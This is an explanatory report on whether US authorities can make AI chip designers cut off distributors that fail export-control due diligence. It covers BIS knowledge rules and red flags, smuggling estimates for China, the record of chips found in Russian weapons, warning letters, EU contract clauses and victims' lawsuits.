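# Making AI chip designers cut off distributors that fail due diligence: legal powers, leverage and commercial costs

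## How AI chips reach buyers and what each seller must check

AI chips are processors built for training and running artificial intelligence models. American firms, especially Nvidia, design most of the advanced ones, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted their sale to China, partly because the chips help the Chinese military. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls within the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need its approval, and for which countries and buyers. Chips have still reached China without that approval. In the known cases they went through intermediaries, which are firms between the chip designer and the final user that build servers, distribute them, resell them or place orders for others.

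Some of those intermediaries check their customers badly. The designer supplies them, either directly or through another company. Whether the US government could make the designer stop supplying them, and whether that would do much good, depends on who handles a chip on its way to the user and what each of them is legally expected to find out.

### From the designer to the user

Nvidia hires other firms to make the hardware it designs. In Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), chief executive Jensen Huang lists the contractors for the production now starting in the United States: the foundry TSMC makes the chips in Arizona, Amkor and SPIL package them, and Foxconn and Wistron assemble the finished machines in Texas. Contractors in Asia do the same work on a larger scale. In a common arrangement, a server assembler such as Supermicro or Dell buys the chips and builds them into servers, often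 eight to a machine. The assembler sells the servers to a distributor or directly to a cloud company, which rents out computing time to customers who want to train or run models.

The goods change owner several times on the way, and each owner has a clear view of about one buyer ahead.

| Firm | What it holds | When it answers for a shipment abroad | Whom it can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | The design, then finished chips until it sells them | When it sends chips abroad itself | Its direct customers |
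| Foundry, packaging firm | Chips in production | When it ships finished chips across a border | The designer |
| Server assembler | The servers it builds | When it ships them to another country | The firm that placed the order |
| Distributor or reseller | Stock, between purchase and sale | When it sends the goods on | Its own customer |
| Cloud company | Servers in a data centre | When it moves them or hands them to another firm | Its tenants |
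| Final user | Servers, or only rented time on them | When it moves servers it owns | Nobody further on |

BIS defines the exporter as the person in the United States with the authority to "determine and control the sending of items out of the United States". The chip designer is often not that person. If Nvidia sells chips to an assembler in California, and the assembler ships servers to Malaysia, the assembler is the exporter. If TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan and Nvidia sells them to an assembler there, nobody ships anything out of the United States. US law still covers those chips, because BIS claims authority over advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology. A firm that moves them from one foreign country to another is a "reexporter" and may need a licence, as an exporter would. The firm that ships the chips must get the licence, and the designer is seldom the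 firm that ships a server to China.

Smugglers have also bought chips inside the United States, where a domestic sale needs no export licence. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, a case against a network that allegedly shipped or tried to ship at least $160 million worth of AI chips to Hong Kong and the Chinese mainland. *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that the network allegedly used straw purchasers and American warehouses to make the chips appear to be for customers in the US or in places such as Taiwan and Thailand. Workers allegedly relabelled the chips with an invented brand and declared them as "adapters". If the allegations are true, the original seller made an ordinary domestic sale and the smuggler was the exporter.

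Nvidia has only partial information about where its chips go after it sells them. Its *Segment Information*, a note to its accounts for the year to January 2026, separates direct customers, such as distributors, assemblers and some cloud companies, from indirect customers, who buy through them. Nvidia reports revenue by the location of the direct customer's headquarters and warns that the end customer and the shipping address may be elsewhere. It estimates that end customers in the United States and Europe accounted for 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers. Large orders can also lead Nvidia to inspect the site. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, quotes a press account of a broker who was arranging a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company, which was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff to make sure the equipment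 was properly installed.

So the designer is neither blind nor fully informed, and a good deal turns on what the law makes of partial information.

### What counts as knowing

According to Morrison Foerster, whether a shipment needs a licence depends on what the item is, which country it is going to, who will use it and for what. A seller can find the first on a data sheet, but for the rest it relies largely on what the buyer says, which is why the meaning of "knowledge" matters.

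Under BIS rules, a firm knows a fact if it is certain of it or has "an awareness of a high probability" that the fact exists or will come about. Officials may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or "willful avoidance of facts". This definition is the main source of legal risk for a designer that ships nothing abroad itself, because no firm may go ahead with a deal when it knows that an export violation has occurred or is about to occur. A designer selling to an assembler in Texas needs no export licence, but it may not sell the chips if it is aware of a high probability that those chips will end up in China illegally.

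BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* of the export regulations sets out the procedure for sellers. BIS notes that these "know your customer" instructions do not themselves change the law. A seller first looks for red flags, meaning facts about a sale that suggest an improper user or destination. If it finds none, it may take the customer's word, and there is "no affirmative duty upon exporters to inquire". If it finds one, it must ask about the end use, the end user and the destination, then reassess the whole deal. If the answers do not resolve the doubt, the seller should either refuse the sale or give BIS the facts and wait.

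Any credit department would notice many of the standing red flags, such as a buyer who is vague about what the product is for, offers cash where financing is normal, turns down routine installation, or gives a freight forwarder as the final destination. Another red flag is a distributor ordering goods that it could never use itself and that the supplier would ordinarily customise or install for the end user. The real owner is then unknown, and the seller has to find out who it is before going ahead. BIS lists advanced computing items among the goods for which a seller would typically know the real owner.

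BIS also tells sellers not to "self-blind", which means cutting off information that would reach them in the normal course of business. For instance, a firm may not tell its sales staff to keep customers from mentioning the destination. Such a policy gives no protection and usually makes the penalty worse. Managers also can't excuse themselves by saying that only their subordinates knew, because the law can treat one employee's knowledge as the whole company's.

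The duty to inquire arises from information that comes to the firm. The rule against self-blinding bars a company from blocking that information but does not plainly require it to look for more. This gap matters particularly for designers. A designer that has never asked its distributors to name their customers has arguably not blocked any information, and if it starts collecting the names, it will see more red flags and have to act on them.

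BIS brings civil cases and can fine a firm for shipping without a required licence even if the firm did not know it needed one. The Justice Department brings criminal cases, which require proof of wilful or knowing misconduct. Civil and criminal cases often run in parallel. Morrison Foerster describe a July 2025 resolution with an American maker of chip-design software, over exports to a Chinese entity under US restrictions, that combined a $95 million administrative penalty with $45 million in forfeitures. Individuals can go to prison, and companies face fines, probation, audits and annual reporting. The civil rule on unlicensed shipping mostly does not apply to a designer that is not the exporter, so any case against such a designer would probably depend on what it knew.

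### The guidance of May 2025 and May 2026

On 13 May 2025 BIS greatly widened the range of facts that ought to make a seller of AI chips ask questions. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) has eleven new red flags, and they fall roughly into these groups:

- **Buying history.** The customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began, or its purchases rose sharply afterwards.
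- **Address and identity.** The customer gives only a residential address for a quantity no private person would need. It has little presence online, or its English and other-language websites differ in ways that raise doubts. The reported end user sits in a virtual office, a law office or a shipping depot, or shares an address with a party on a US restricted list.
- **Ownership and destination.** The seller cannot learn where the goods will be installed, or whether the buyer's parent company is in China. The purchaser's address is in a country that requires a licence.
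- **Role in the deal.** The named recipient is a freight forwarder, a mail centre or some other business with no use for large numbers of chips.
- **Data centres and cloud companies.** The data centre cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and floor space to run the servers, or the cloud company cannot confirm that its users do not have their headquarters in China.

BIS adds seven steps that a seller should take with a new customer. The seller should check when the customer was founded, who owns it and whether its line of business fits the order. It should tell the customer that the goods fall under US controls, and obtain a signed certificate naming every party to the deal and the intended use. It should get a written statement from the data centre that the end user may operate there and that the site can run the equipment, preferably backed by a visit or an independent auditor. It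 should look more closely at data centres above ten megawatts, since they could give Chinese companies remote access to many chips at once.

The best practices at the end include a pass-down clause, in which the customer attests that it will obey the US rules and impose them on its own customers. BIS also suggests asking for the name and address of the known end user and, if the customer will resell the goods, of the next buyer. The pass-down clause goes further because it puts duties on firms that the seller never deals with. These are only suggestions, and BIS invites firms that already use customer certificates to consider "whether it is worth adding" them. BIS does not tell designers anywhere in the guidance to stop supplying a distributor that checks its customers carelessly. The prohibition applies to individual sales that the seller knows to be bad.

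The flags catch the kind of scheme that prosecutors have since described. In August 2025 the Justice Department charged two people who allegedly sent chips to China through ALX Solutions, a California company formed twenty days after BIS began requiring licences for the chips in question. According to Morrison Foerster's summary of the complaint, the company named freight forwarders as final recipients and took payment from firms that were not receiving the goods. But the flags also catch many honest buyers, because any AI company founded after October 2022 trips the first one. This adds work but isn't a flaw in the flags, since they oblige the seller to ask questions that an honest start-up can answer. For AI chips, however, the old permission to take a customer's word now covers mainly familiar buyers.

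BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, dated 31 May 2026, states that a seller needs a licence for advanced chips whenever the buyer, or the buyer's ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. This applies wherever the buyer itself is located, so a seller needs a licence to supply a Malaysian company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China.

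BIS says this rule has been in force since 17 November 2023 and blames later rulemaking for the confusion. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, moved the requirement to a different part of the regulations. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that scheme, and some sellers were unsure whether the older requirement still applied. Reuters interpreted the guidance as closing a potential loophole, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Moves to Close AI Chip Loophole for China Firms Abroad* (2026). Tom's Hardware cited a South China Morning Post report that Chinese AI firms had legally bought chips, perhaps hundreds of thousands according to one source, through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. Under BIS's interpretation, those purchases already required licences. The agency nevertheless told genuine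 data-centre operators that, until further notice, they need not stop using the chips they have.

A delivery address proves very little, so a seller has to trace each buyer's ownership to the top. This is much easier when the buyer is a listed cloud company than when it is a two-year-old trading firm in Singapore. Since November 2026, BIS has also required licences for most sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

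### How checks fail, and why supply stops

Saying that a distributor "failed due diligence" can refer to at least three different faults, which call for different responses.

Under the BIS instructions, a seller may lawfully ask no questions as long as nothing about the sale looks odd. Once something does, failing to ask is a breach of duty. For example, prosecutors allege that four people used Janford Realtor, a Florida company with no legitimate role in the chip industry, to buy controlled chips and send them to China. An order for AI chips from a company with "Realtor" in its name gives a supplier an obvious reason to ask why it wants them.

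A seller may also ask, get a worrying answer and ship anyway. This is legally the most serious of the three failures, because the answer is evidence that the seller knew. It includes cases where someone inside the firm is part of the scheme, as prosecutors allege of several people at the assembler Supermicro.

A seller may also ask in good faith and be deceived. According to the indictment, the Janford defendants created fake contracts to make it seem that the chips were going to users in Malaysia and Thailand. A seller that checks such papers reasonably and sees no red flags has done what BIS asks. Threatening to cut that seller off may make it somewhat more careful, but cannot enable it to detect a good forgery. The threat should work better on firms that do not ask or do not listen, since they could change their behavior immediately if they had a reason to.

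The three are hard to tell apart from outside, because a distributor that ignored warning signs has a motive to say it was deceived, and the paperwork may look the same in both cases.

Cut-offs also need sorting by cause. Some follow a legal order. BIS can place a foreign firm on its Entity List, after which suppliers need a licence to sell it US-controlled goods, and BIS warned in 2025 that it may do so even where the firm has broken no rule. Others follow official pressure, when an agency asks or warns but does not order. Sometimes the supplier decides for itself, to protect its name or to avoid a legal risk it foresees. The Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* reported that servers with Dell and Asus logos were on sale in China. Both companies said they took action against partners who failed to comply, and the report did not suggest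 that the server makers knew where their products had gone.

An order binds every supplier, so the barred firm cannot lawfully turn to a rival chip designer. When a company cuts the firm off by its own choice, other suppliers are not bound, and the firm may go on buying the same chips from another distributor unless the designer forbids that too. A supplier acting without an order also needs a contractual right to stop supplying. Morrison Foerster advises companies that supply or run AI infrastructure to include audit rights and termination triggers in their contracts where they can. Official pressure is the hardest of the three to identify, because a company that yields to a quiet request may prefer to present the decision as its own.

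### How many chips get through, and at what price

The most detailed public estimate of AI chip smuggling into China is Epoch AI's, from April 2026. It puts the total through the end of 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with 90% confidence and a median of 660,000. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, so a faster chip counts as more than one. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

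Epoch AI estimated these figures in two ways. The first starts with chips leaving lawful channels. The researchers added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations during 2024 and 2025, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. They lowered this total because some allegations may be false or exaggerated, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Their central guess, informed partly by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that about a quarter of diversion is detected. The main text gives a plausible range of 10% to 80%, though a note gives the upper end as 60%. This method produces a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

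The second estimate starts with the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. The researchers multiplied the number of sellers by the volume each one handles. They assumed 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, most of them handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. They then scaled the result up to include chips that never pass through such sellers. The median estimate is 700,000 chips. For both estimates, they ran a simulation that repeatedly draws a random value for every uncertain input and computes the total. They then combined the results, giving more weight to the diversion estimate.

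Two independent methods give similar numbers, but neither is very firm. Two cases, the Supermicro charges and the apparently missing chips of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, make up almost nine-tenths of the computing power in the table of alleged diversions. Epoch AI notes that most of the allegations were still unproven in court. The market-based estimate borrows its method and several inputs from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, so the rough agreement between the two groups' totals is weaker confirmation than it looks. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but called the data "patchy and likely unreliable".

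Customs records are a better cross-check because they don't rely on brokers or reporters. An analysis on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page in September 2026 found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap could have innocent causes, but its size is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling on that route alone. It seems safe to say that hundreds of thousands of chips have been smuggled, but the evidence doesn't seem to support a much more precise estimate.

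These totals exclude chips located outside China that Chinese companies use by renting time in foreign data centres or through foreign subsidiaries.

The price of smuggled chips is less certain than their number. Epoch AI suggests that resale prices in China may be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, but the markups in its table of deals vary widely. One broker sold about 2,000 chips, worth about $50 million at the manufacturer's price, for about $103 million. Another sold 4,800 chips, worth $180 million, for $230 million, a markup of 28%. The premium also changes with supply. According to Tom's Hardware's *Underground network smuggles Nvidia's AI GPUs into China despite US sanctions*, prices had fallen by mid-2024 as more chips arrived and buyers stopped panicking. A year later, a distributor told the Financial Times that there was no shortage.

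Before the costs of smuggling, even the lower markup would bring in $28 million on a $100 million order, and selling at double the manufacturer's price would bring in $100 million. Fortune (2026) reports that in March 2024 a New York marketing executive allegedly drafted a message seeking partners to move Nvidia chips to China and called the business "lucrative". A reseller has to weigh the gain from such an offer against the chance of getting caught and the value of its future supply. A designer acting alone can change only the value of future supply, which doesn't matter to a firm set up for a single deal.

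## Chips in Russian weapons: orders, letters and contract clauses

Like Chinese AI companies, Russian arms makers have obtained American chips by buying from intermediaries in other countries. Governments have been trying to stop them since February 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine and the United States and its allies restricted chip sales to Russia. They have tried requests, warning letters, blacklists and contract clauses, and victims of Russian attacks have gone to court. The record of these efforts is longer than the one for AI chips, so it gives a better idea of what each method can make a chip company do.

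Most of the parts in Russian missiles and drones are ordinary components, such as amplifiers, timing chips and power controllers. They are cheap, are also used in cars and factory equipment, and sell in huge numbers through distributors and websites. An AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and has far fewer plausible buyers, so its maker has a better chance of checking each of them.

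### How the parts kept arriving

The controls slowed the trade at first. KSE Institute, a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, estimated that Russia's monthly imports of battlefield goods fell from about $1.04 billion before the sanctions to an average of $565 million in the six months after them. From January to October 2023 the average was back up to $932 million, only 10% below the old level. These figures appear in *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine*, a September 2024 report by the Democratic staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Russian buyers probably paid more per part than before, so the number of parts may have recovered less than their total value.

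The staff focused on Texas Instruments, Analog Devices, AMD and Intel. According to Naval Technology, these four companies made more than 40% of nearly 2,500 components that investigators had analysed in Russian weapons. Analog Devices accounted for about 16%, Texas Instruments for 15%, and AMD and Intel for 5% each.

The four companies' combined unit exports to Kazakhstan were more than 550 times higher in 2023 than in 2021. Exports to Armenia were nearly 12 times higher and exports to Turkey 2.4 times higher. The Kazakh increase is presumably so large mainly because the starting figure was very low, but the staff could find few explanations for these surges other than the war. Exports to Hong Kong and mainland China fell over the same period, even though most of the chips still reaching Russia came through them. Ordinary trade with China is so large that enough chips to supply an arms industry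 could pass through without noticeably changing the total, so a chip company watching its sales by country would have noticed the surge in Kazakhstan but not the diversion through Hong Kong.

American chips were still reaching Russian weapons in 2026. YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026) relays a Kyiv Independent story about a drone that Ukraine shot down on 12 August. According to Ukrainian military intelligence, it held timing chips with an American company's markings and dates as late as March 2026. The newest chips were less than six months old when the drone was shot down, so they did not come from old stock. Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, said that Western parts usually pass through "a chain of three or four intermediaries". With that many intermediaries, the chipmaker's own customer may be honest, and the firm that ships to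 Russia may never have dealt with the chipmaker.

### What officials asked for, and what the companies did

In early 2024 officials from BIS, the State Department and the Treasury met the chief executives of the four companies and asked them to take specific steps. BIS gave each company customs data and asked it to check the names against its own records, including any it had of its distributors' customers. All four found firms that posed a risk of diversion and moved to end sales to them, although nobody had ordered them to. AMD then ran a special report through a commercial risk-analysis program, found 11 more suspect firms and gave their names to BIS.

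The request worked, but the Senate subcommittee staff thought the companies should not have needed it. Similar data was already on the market, and a KSE Institute report had used it in June 2023. Several banks then contacted the institute to ask what warning signs it was seeing. Elina Ribakova of the Kyiv School of Economics told the subcommittee that no chip company had contacted it.

The companies were also slow to help people tracing parts from the battlefield. Conflict Armament Research, a group that documents captured weapons, sends a chipmaker a trace request when it finds one of the company's parts. A full answer includes the date of manufacture, the distributor that received the part and, if the maker knows it, the intended user. This can identify the distributor that let the part through. AMD gave this kind of information after three or four months. Intel took one to 14 months, and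 once answered a question about distribution by pointing to the list of authorised distributors on its website. Texas Instruments had received more than 100 requests since August 2022 and had sent the group no findings by July 2024. Analog Devices had not engaged with any of the group's 20 requests to it by March 2024. The company told the staff that it contacted the group that July, after learning that the US government trusted the group.

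None of the four companies carried out the annual audits of every distributor's export checks that the staff recommended. AMD and Analog Devices covered export controls in every distributor audit but did not audit every distributor each year. An AMD official described these audits as "not difficult" and "scripted". Intel said its distributor audits, which were mainly commercial, included export compliance, but acknowledged that some left it out. Texas Instruments had a contractual right to audit its distributors for export compliance but used it only when it had a particular concern, and had not done so since the invasion.

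Texas Instruments did not treat even a detailed tip as a sufficient concern to audit a distributor. In July 2023 someone emailed the company to report that a customer of its largest distributor was involved in sending chips to Russia, and included the part families and photographs of the boxes. Texas Instruments investigated and blocked the customer, as did the distributor, but Texas Instruments never audited the distributor. Blocking the customer was the obvious response and may have been all the law required, but it did not explain how the customer had passed the distributor's checks or show whether others had passed in the same way.

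In its defence, each company told the subcommittee that diversion did not come mainly from its direct customers. The staff replied that it must then come from those customers' own customers, which is a reason to examine how distributors choose them. AMD said that it audits in response to specific risks, and that it had not audited its own compliance department since the invasion because it had identified no such risks. Texas Instruments let people buy on its website if they ticked a box to say that they were not military users. It said the site also explained the export rules and required buyers to accept them.

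Senator Blumenthal (2024), who chaired the subcommittee, said the manufacturers were "objectively and consciously failing" to keep their technology from Russia. The staff's findings support "objectively" better than "consciously", because they document slow and patchy checks but no sale that a company made knowing the chips would go to Russia.

Analog Devices made the largest changes. It stopped selling to brokers and resellers and through third-party websites, and set up a team to look for suspicious orders. In fiscal 2023 the team blocked $66 million of sales, about 0.5% of the company's roughly $12.3 billion in revenue. The true loss may have been smaller, because the company could sell some of those parts to other customers. Days before the subcommittee's hearing in September 2024, it said it would audit all its distributors' export controls annually from the next fiscal year. So a chipmaker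 can drop a class of risky intermediaries without being ordered to and lose little revenue, at least when they account for a small part of its business.

### From a warning letter to an order

BIS has stronger tools than requests. In guidance to industry that July, BIS (2024) described four kinds of notice it sends privately to companies about suspect customers or products. It also has public lists, which apply to everyone. The table ranks these tools from weakest to strongest.

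| Tool | Whom it binds | What the supplier must do | Compulsory cut-off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier list letter | The recipient | Look closely at deals with the named firms and resolve any red flags | No |
| Project Guardian request | The recipient | Watch for a named party or product; BIS asks it to refuse or suspend the order and call | No, but selling regardless is risky |
| Red flag letter | The recipient | Resolve BIS's suspicion about a customer, refuse the sale or apply for a licence | Only if the suspicion remains |
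| "Is informed" letter | The recipient | Obtain a licence for the sales described | Yes, unless BIS grants a licence |
| Entity List | Anyone dealing in goods under US export rules | Obtain a licence to supply the listed firm | Yes, unless BIS grants a licence |
| Denial order | The denied firm and anyone dealing with it | Stop exporting to it or helping it get exported US goods | Yes, for trade covered by the order |

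A **supplier list letter** names foreign firms that have exported to places or users of concern. BIS may send one to a company that has never dealt with any of the named firms. In March 2024 it began sending lists of firms that, according to commercial trade data, had been diverting high-priority goods to Russia. Russia seeks these goods, which fall into 50 customs categories and include many chips, for its weapons. The recipient may still sell to a listed firm if it checks carefully and finds nothing wrong.

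In a **Project Guardian request**, BIS asks a company to look out for a particular party or for inquiries about a particular product. If the company receives such an order, BIS wants it to refuse the order, or at least suspend it, and call the local enforcement office. A company that voluntarily provides information in response earns credit with BIS in any later case against it, even one over unrelated conduct.

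BIS sends a supplier a **red flag letter** when a customer may have unlawfully passed on the same type of item that the supplier had sold it before. The supplier has to find positive information that the customer has stopped, which can be difficult when the customer is a trading company in Hong Kong. If it cannot, it must either give up the sale or ask BIS for a licence. It should also keep a detailed record of how it reached its decision.

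Arnold & Porter's *US Commerce Department Warns of Export Diversion Risks* (2024) treats these three notices as requests for voluntary action. That is formally correct, but ignoring either of the last two carries legal risk. BIS regards a Guardian request or a red flag letter as notice of a high probability that a violation may occur, so a supplier that went ahead with the sale could hardly claim ignorance later, and BIS would treat the sale as an aggravating factor. A cautious company would probably treat a red flag letter much like an order not to supply that customer.

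An **"is informed" letter** is also a formal order. BIS uses it to require one company to get a licence for particular goods, buyers, destinations or activities, and the company breaks the law if it sells without one. In August 2022, BIS used such letters to make Nvidia and AMD seek licences before sending their most advanced AI chips to China. But a letter binds only its recipient, so if BIS sent one to Texas Instruments about a distributor, the distributor could still order from Analog Devices.

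The **Entity List** closes that gap, because it applies to every supplier. BIS may list a firm that it reasonably believes to be involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or to "pose a significant risk of being or becoming involved". To list a careless distributor, BIS would need grounds to believe that the firm posed such a risk, and the approval of a committee with members from the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and Commerce. By August 2024 BIS had listed more than 1,000 parties over suspected links to Russian military activity. But a listing does not stop the owners from registering another company. To address this, BIS listed eight addresses in Hong Kong in June 2024, so suppliers needed a licence to sell to any firm using them.

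A **denial order** bars a person from taking part in exports from the United States. BIS can issue a temporary order for up to 180 days to prevent an imminent violation, without first hearing from the other side, and can renew it. After a conviction for smuggling or certain other crimes, BIS can deny a person's export privileges for up to ten years. Other companies may not export US-controlled goods to the denied firm or help it obtain goods exported from the United States. The order can name an American company, so it is better suited than the Entity List to a distributor in California. It generally does not forbid domestic sales of goods that will stay in the United States.

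All the compulsory tools depend on BIS identifying a problem first. None requires a chip designer to stop supplying a distributor merely because the distributor's checks are poor. BIS could bring this about by listing the distributor or by sending the designer an "is informed" letter about it, but it would have to learn which distributors were careless, and the designer is usually better placed to know.

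BIS also has to use its tools. Fortune (2024) reported that in December 2024 Blumenthal cited news reports that Russia's military was still acquiring Texas Instruments parts through front companies in Hong Kong. According to YAC News, BIS has imposed six corporate penalties totalling $5.6 million over exports to Russia since January 2025, and over the same period it fined one company, Applied Materials, $252 million over exports to China. YAC News also reports that BIS added no one to the Entity List for more than a year, until 25 November 2026, when it listed seven companies that it accused of diverting advanced computing chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July that its penalties had risen more than 18-fold from 2024 to 2025. This seems compatible with the other figures if BIS has put most of its effort into China cases, in which case an intermediary selling to Russia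 would have had little reason to worry.

### The case for compulsory checks

BIS had let the companies decide how thoroughly to check their distributors. In December 2024 the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a second staff report under the same title, this time about BIS. The staff concluded that BIS already had the power to require chip manufacturers and distributors to include specific elements in their compliance programmes and to submit those programmes to outside review. BIS officials acknowledged in two briefings that no law obliged them to rely on cooperation. If the staff are right, the government would not need a new statute to make chip companies audit their distributors. But BIS had not written such a rule, so no court had tested the claim.

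BIS officials preferred cooperation because they could ask companies for something specific and get it quickly, whereas a single rule would have to fit both manufacturers and distributors, whose businesses differ. Matthew Axelrod, then the head of export enforcement, called partnership with industry and universities "a cornerstone" of the agency's strategy, as Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Suggests Exporters Use New Screening Database to Minimize Russia Risks* (2024) reported. In early 2024, BIS gave the four companies customs data and they acted on it without an order, which is good evidence for this view.

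The Senate subcommittee staff replied that multibillion-dollar technology companies should have been doing many of these things without being asked. From fiscal 2022 to May 2024, BIS reviewed the compliance plans of only four chip-related companies, all of which had volunteered. None of the four companies under investigation was among them. Because BIS depended on the companies' goodwill, its officials repeatedly warned the staff that Senate requests for certain records might make them less cooperative, in effect asking Congress for less scrutiny of the firms BIS regulated.

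The staff recommended that BIS make parts of a compliance programme mandatory and require regular outside reviews. They modelled this on anti-money-laundering law, which requires businesses such as money transmitters to have their programmes independently audited. Banks must check their customers and report suspicious activity, and they pay heavy fines when they fail, which helps explain why banks rang KSE Institute and chip companies did not.

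Outside reviews would also take some work off BIS, which is short of staff. It had 11 export control officers abroad, in nine countries. In fiscal 2022 and 2023 combined, it made 1,304 visits to buyers to check for diversion to Russia. Only five were in Armenia, where the four companies' sales had soared, and none were in Georgia.

Audits might change little without penalties. The legal definition of a "knowing" violation includes awareness of a high probability, which covers ignored warning signs, but by December 2024 BIS had never brought a case on that basis. The staff wanted BIS to bring such cases and impose larger fines. They cited Siemens, which paid US authorities $800 million for bribery in 2008, when the previous record in such a case was $44 million. Many companies then invested in serious anti-bribery controls.

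The maximum civil fine for an export violation is $300,000, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. An illegal $20,000 sale of amplifiers could therefore cost a company about $300,000, while an illegal $100 million sale of AI servers could cost it $200 million. Under the same law, a seller of AI chips risks a far larger fine than a seller of missile parts ever did, provided that BIS can show that the seller committed a violation.

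### Europe's compulsory contract clause

The European Union has gone further by regulating exporters' contracts. In December 2023 it added Article 12g to Regulation 833/2014, its main law on trade with Russia. Since 20 March 2024, EU exporters selling certain goods to buyers outside the Union have had to include a contract clause that prohibits re-export to Russia or for use there. The rule covers the high-priority goods, including chips, as well as aviation goods, jet fuel and firearms. It does not apply to sales to partner countries such as the United States, Japan, Britain and Switzerland. Exporters had about a year to bring contracts that predated the rule into compliance.

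The contract must contain "adequate remedies" for a breach. The European Commission has published an optional model clause that lets the exporter terminate the contract and demand a penalty, which the parties set as a percentage of the contract's value or the price of the goods. Under the clause, the buyer must also monitor its own resellers and use its best efforts to keep them from defeating the ban. Article 12g requires the exporter to tell its national authority if it learns of a breach.

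EU law requires the exporter to obtain a right to cut off the buyer. Article 12g does not itself require the exporter to use that right, but an exporter that knowingly kept supplying a buyer that resells to Russia would risk breaking the EU's separate ban on helping to evade sanctions. The right is still valuable because a supplier needs it to cut off a buyer when no order requires the cutoff.

The clause becomes weaker with each resale. The exporter can sue the first buyer but has no contract with later ones, and the first buyer promises only to try to make them comply. The EU has since added a duty that does not depend on contracts. Since 26 December 2024, exporters of high-priority goods have had to assess the risk that their goods will reach Russia and adopt procedures to reduce it, unless they sell only within the EU or to partner countries. This duty is close to what the Senate staff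 wanted from BIS.

There is little evidence about whether the clause works, because breach reports go to national authorities and the contracts are private. The clause also came into force soon after the United States threatened, in December 2023, to sanction foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry, so it would be hard to tell which measure caused any fall in trade. The drone from August 2026 contained an STMicroelectronics microcontroller with a date code from early February 2026 and markings for assembly and testing in Malaysia. One part is not enough to show that the clause has failed, and this one may never have been covered, because STMicroelectronics has its headquarters in Switzerland and Article 12g binds EU exporters. Chips that a non-EU company makes and sells in Asia can reach Russia without anyone having signed a contract containing the clause.

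### Whether victims can sue the maker

People hurt by these weapons cannot enforce BIS letters or European contract clauses, but they can sue for damages. If courts held chipmakers liable for supplying careless distributors, the companies would have a financial reason to stop, whatever BIS did. The US Supreme Court has recently considered a similar claim about guns.

Mexico sued several American gun companies in 2021, alleging that they had helped dealers sell guns illegally to people who supplied the drug cartels. A 2005 federal law bars most suits against gun makers over crimes that other people commit with their products, except where the maker knowingly broke a law on gun sales and so caused the harm. Mexico argued that the exception applied because the companies had aided and abetted the dealers' crimes. In June 2025, the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in *Smith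 & Wesson v. Mexico*.

Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court, started from the rule that an accomplice must take some active step to further a crime and must intend the crime to succeed. An ordinary merchant does not become an accomplice just by knowing that some customers will misuse the goods. She then went through Mexico's main allegations:

- **Supplying rogue dealers.** Mexico did not identify particular illegal sales that the makers had assisted. The makers also sold to independent distributors rather than directly to the dealers.
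- **Failing to control dealers.** Mexico complained, for example, that the makers did not ban bulk sales. This was a failure to act, which rarely amounts to aiding a crime unless the law imposes a separate duty to act.
- **Design and marketing.** The makers' choices may have appealed to cartel members, but they also appealed to many lawful buyers.

A supplier can still be convicted over its sales to a customer. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), the Court upheld the conviction of a drug company that had sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than his practice could need and had encouraged his orders with discounts.

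Kagan's reasoning mostly favours chipmakers. They know that some of their products end up in missiles, but such general knowledge was not enough in the gun case, and they too usually sell through independent distributors. A red flag letter could weaken this defence considerably, since it identifies a particular customer and a type of product. A company that received one and kept selling would be closer to the morphine supplier than to Smith & Wesson. The decision also has limited authority over chip cases, because no law like the 2005 gun statute protects chipmakers, and a plaintiff who alleges negligence has to prove a lack of ordinary care rather than an intention to help a crime.

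Victims of Russian attacks filed five suits in a Dallas county court on 10 December 2025 against Texas Instruments, AMD, Intel and the distributor Mouser Electronics (Curriden, 2025). They claim that the companies sold chips to third parties that the companies knew, or should have known, were passing them on to Russia. In one complaint, about an attack on a large children's hospital, the plaintiffs accuse the companies of "willful ignorance". The defendants moved the cases to federal court within hours, and that court consolidated them. According to The Texas Lawbook, the plaintiffs later gave up trying to return the cases to state court.

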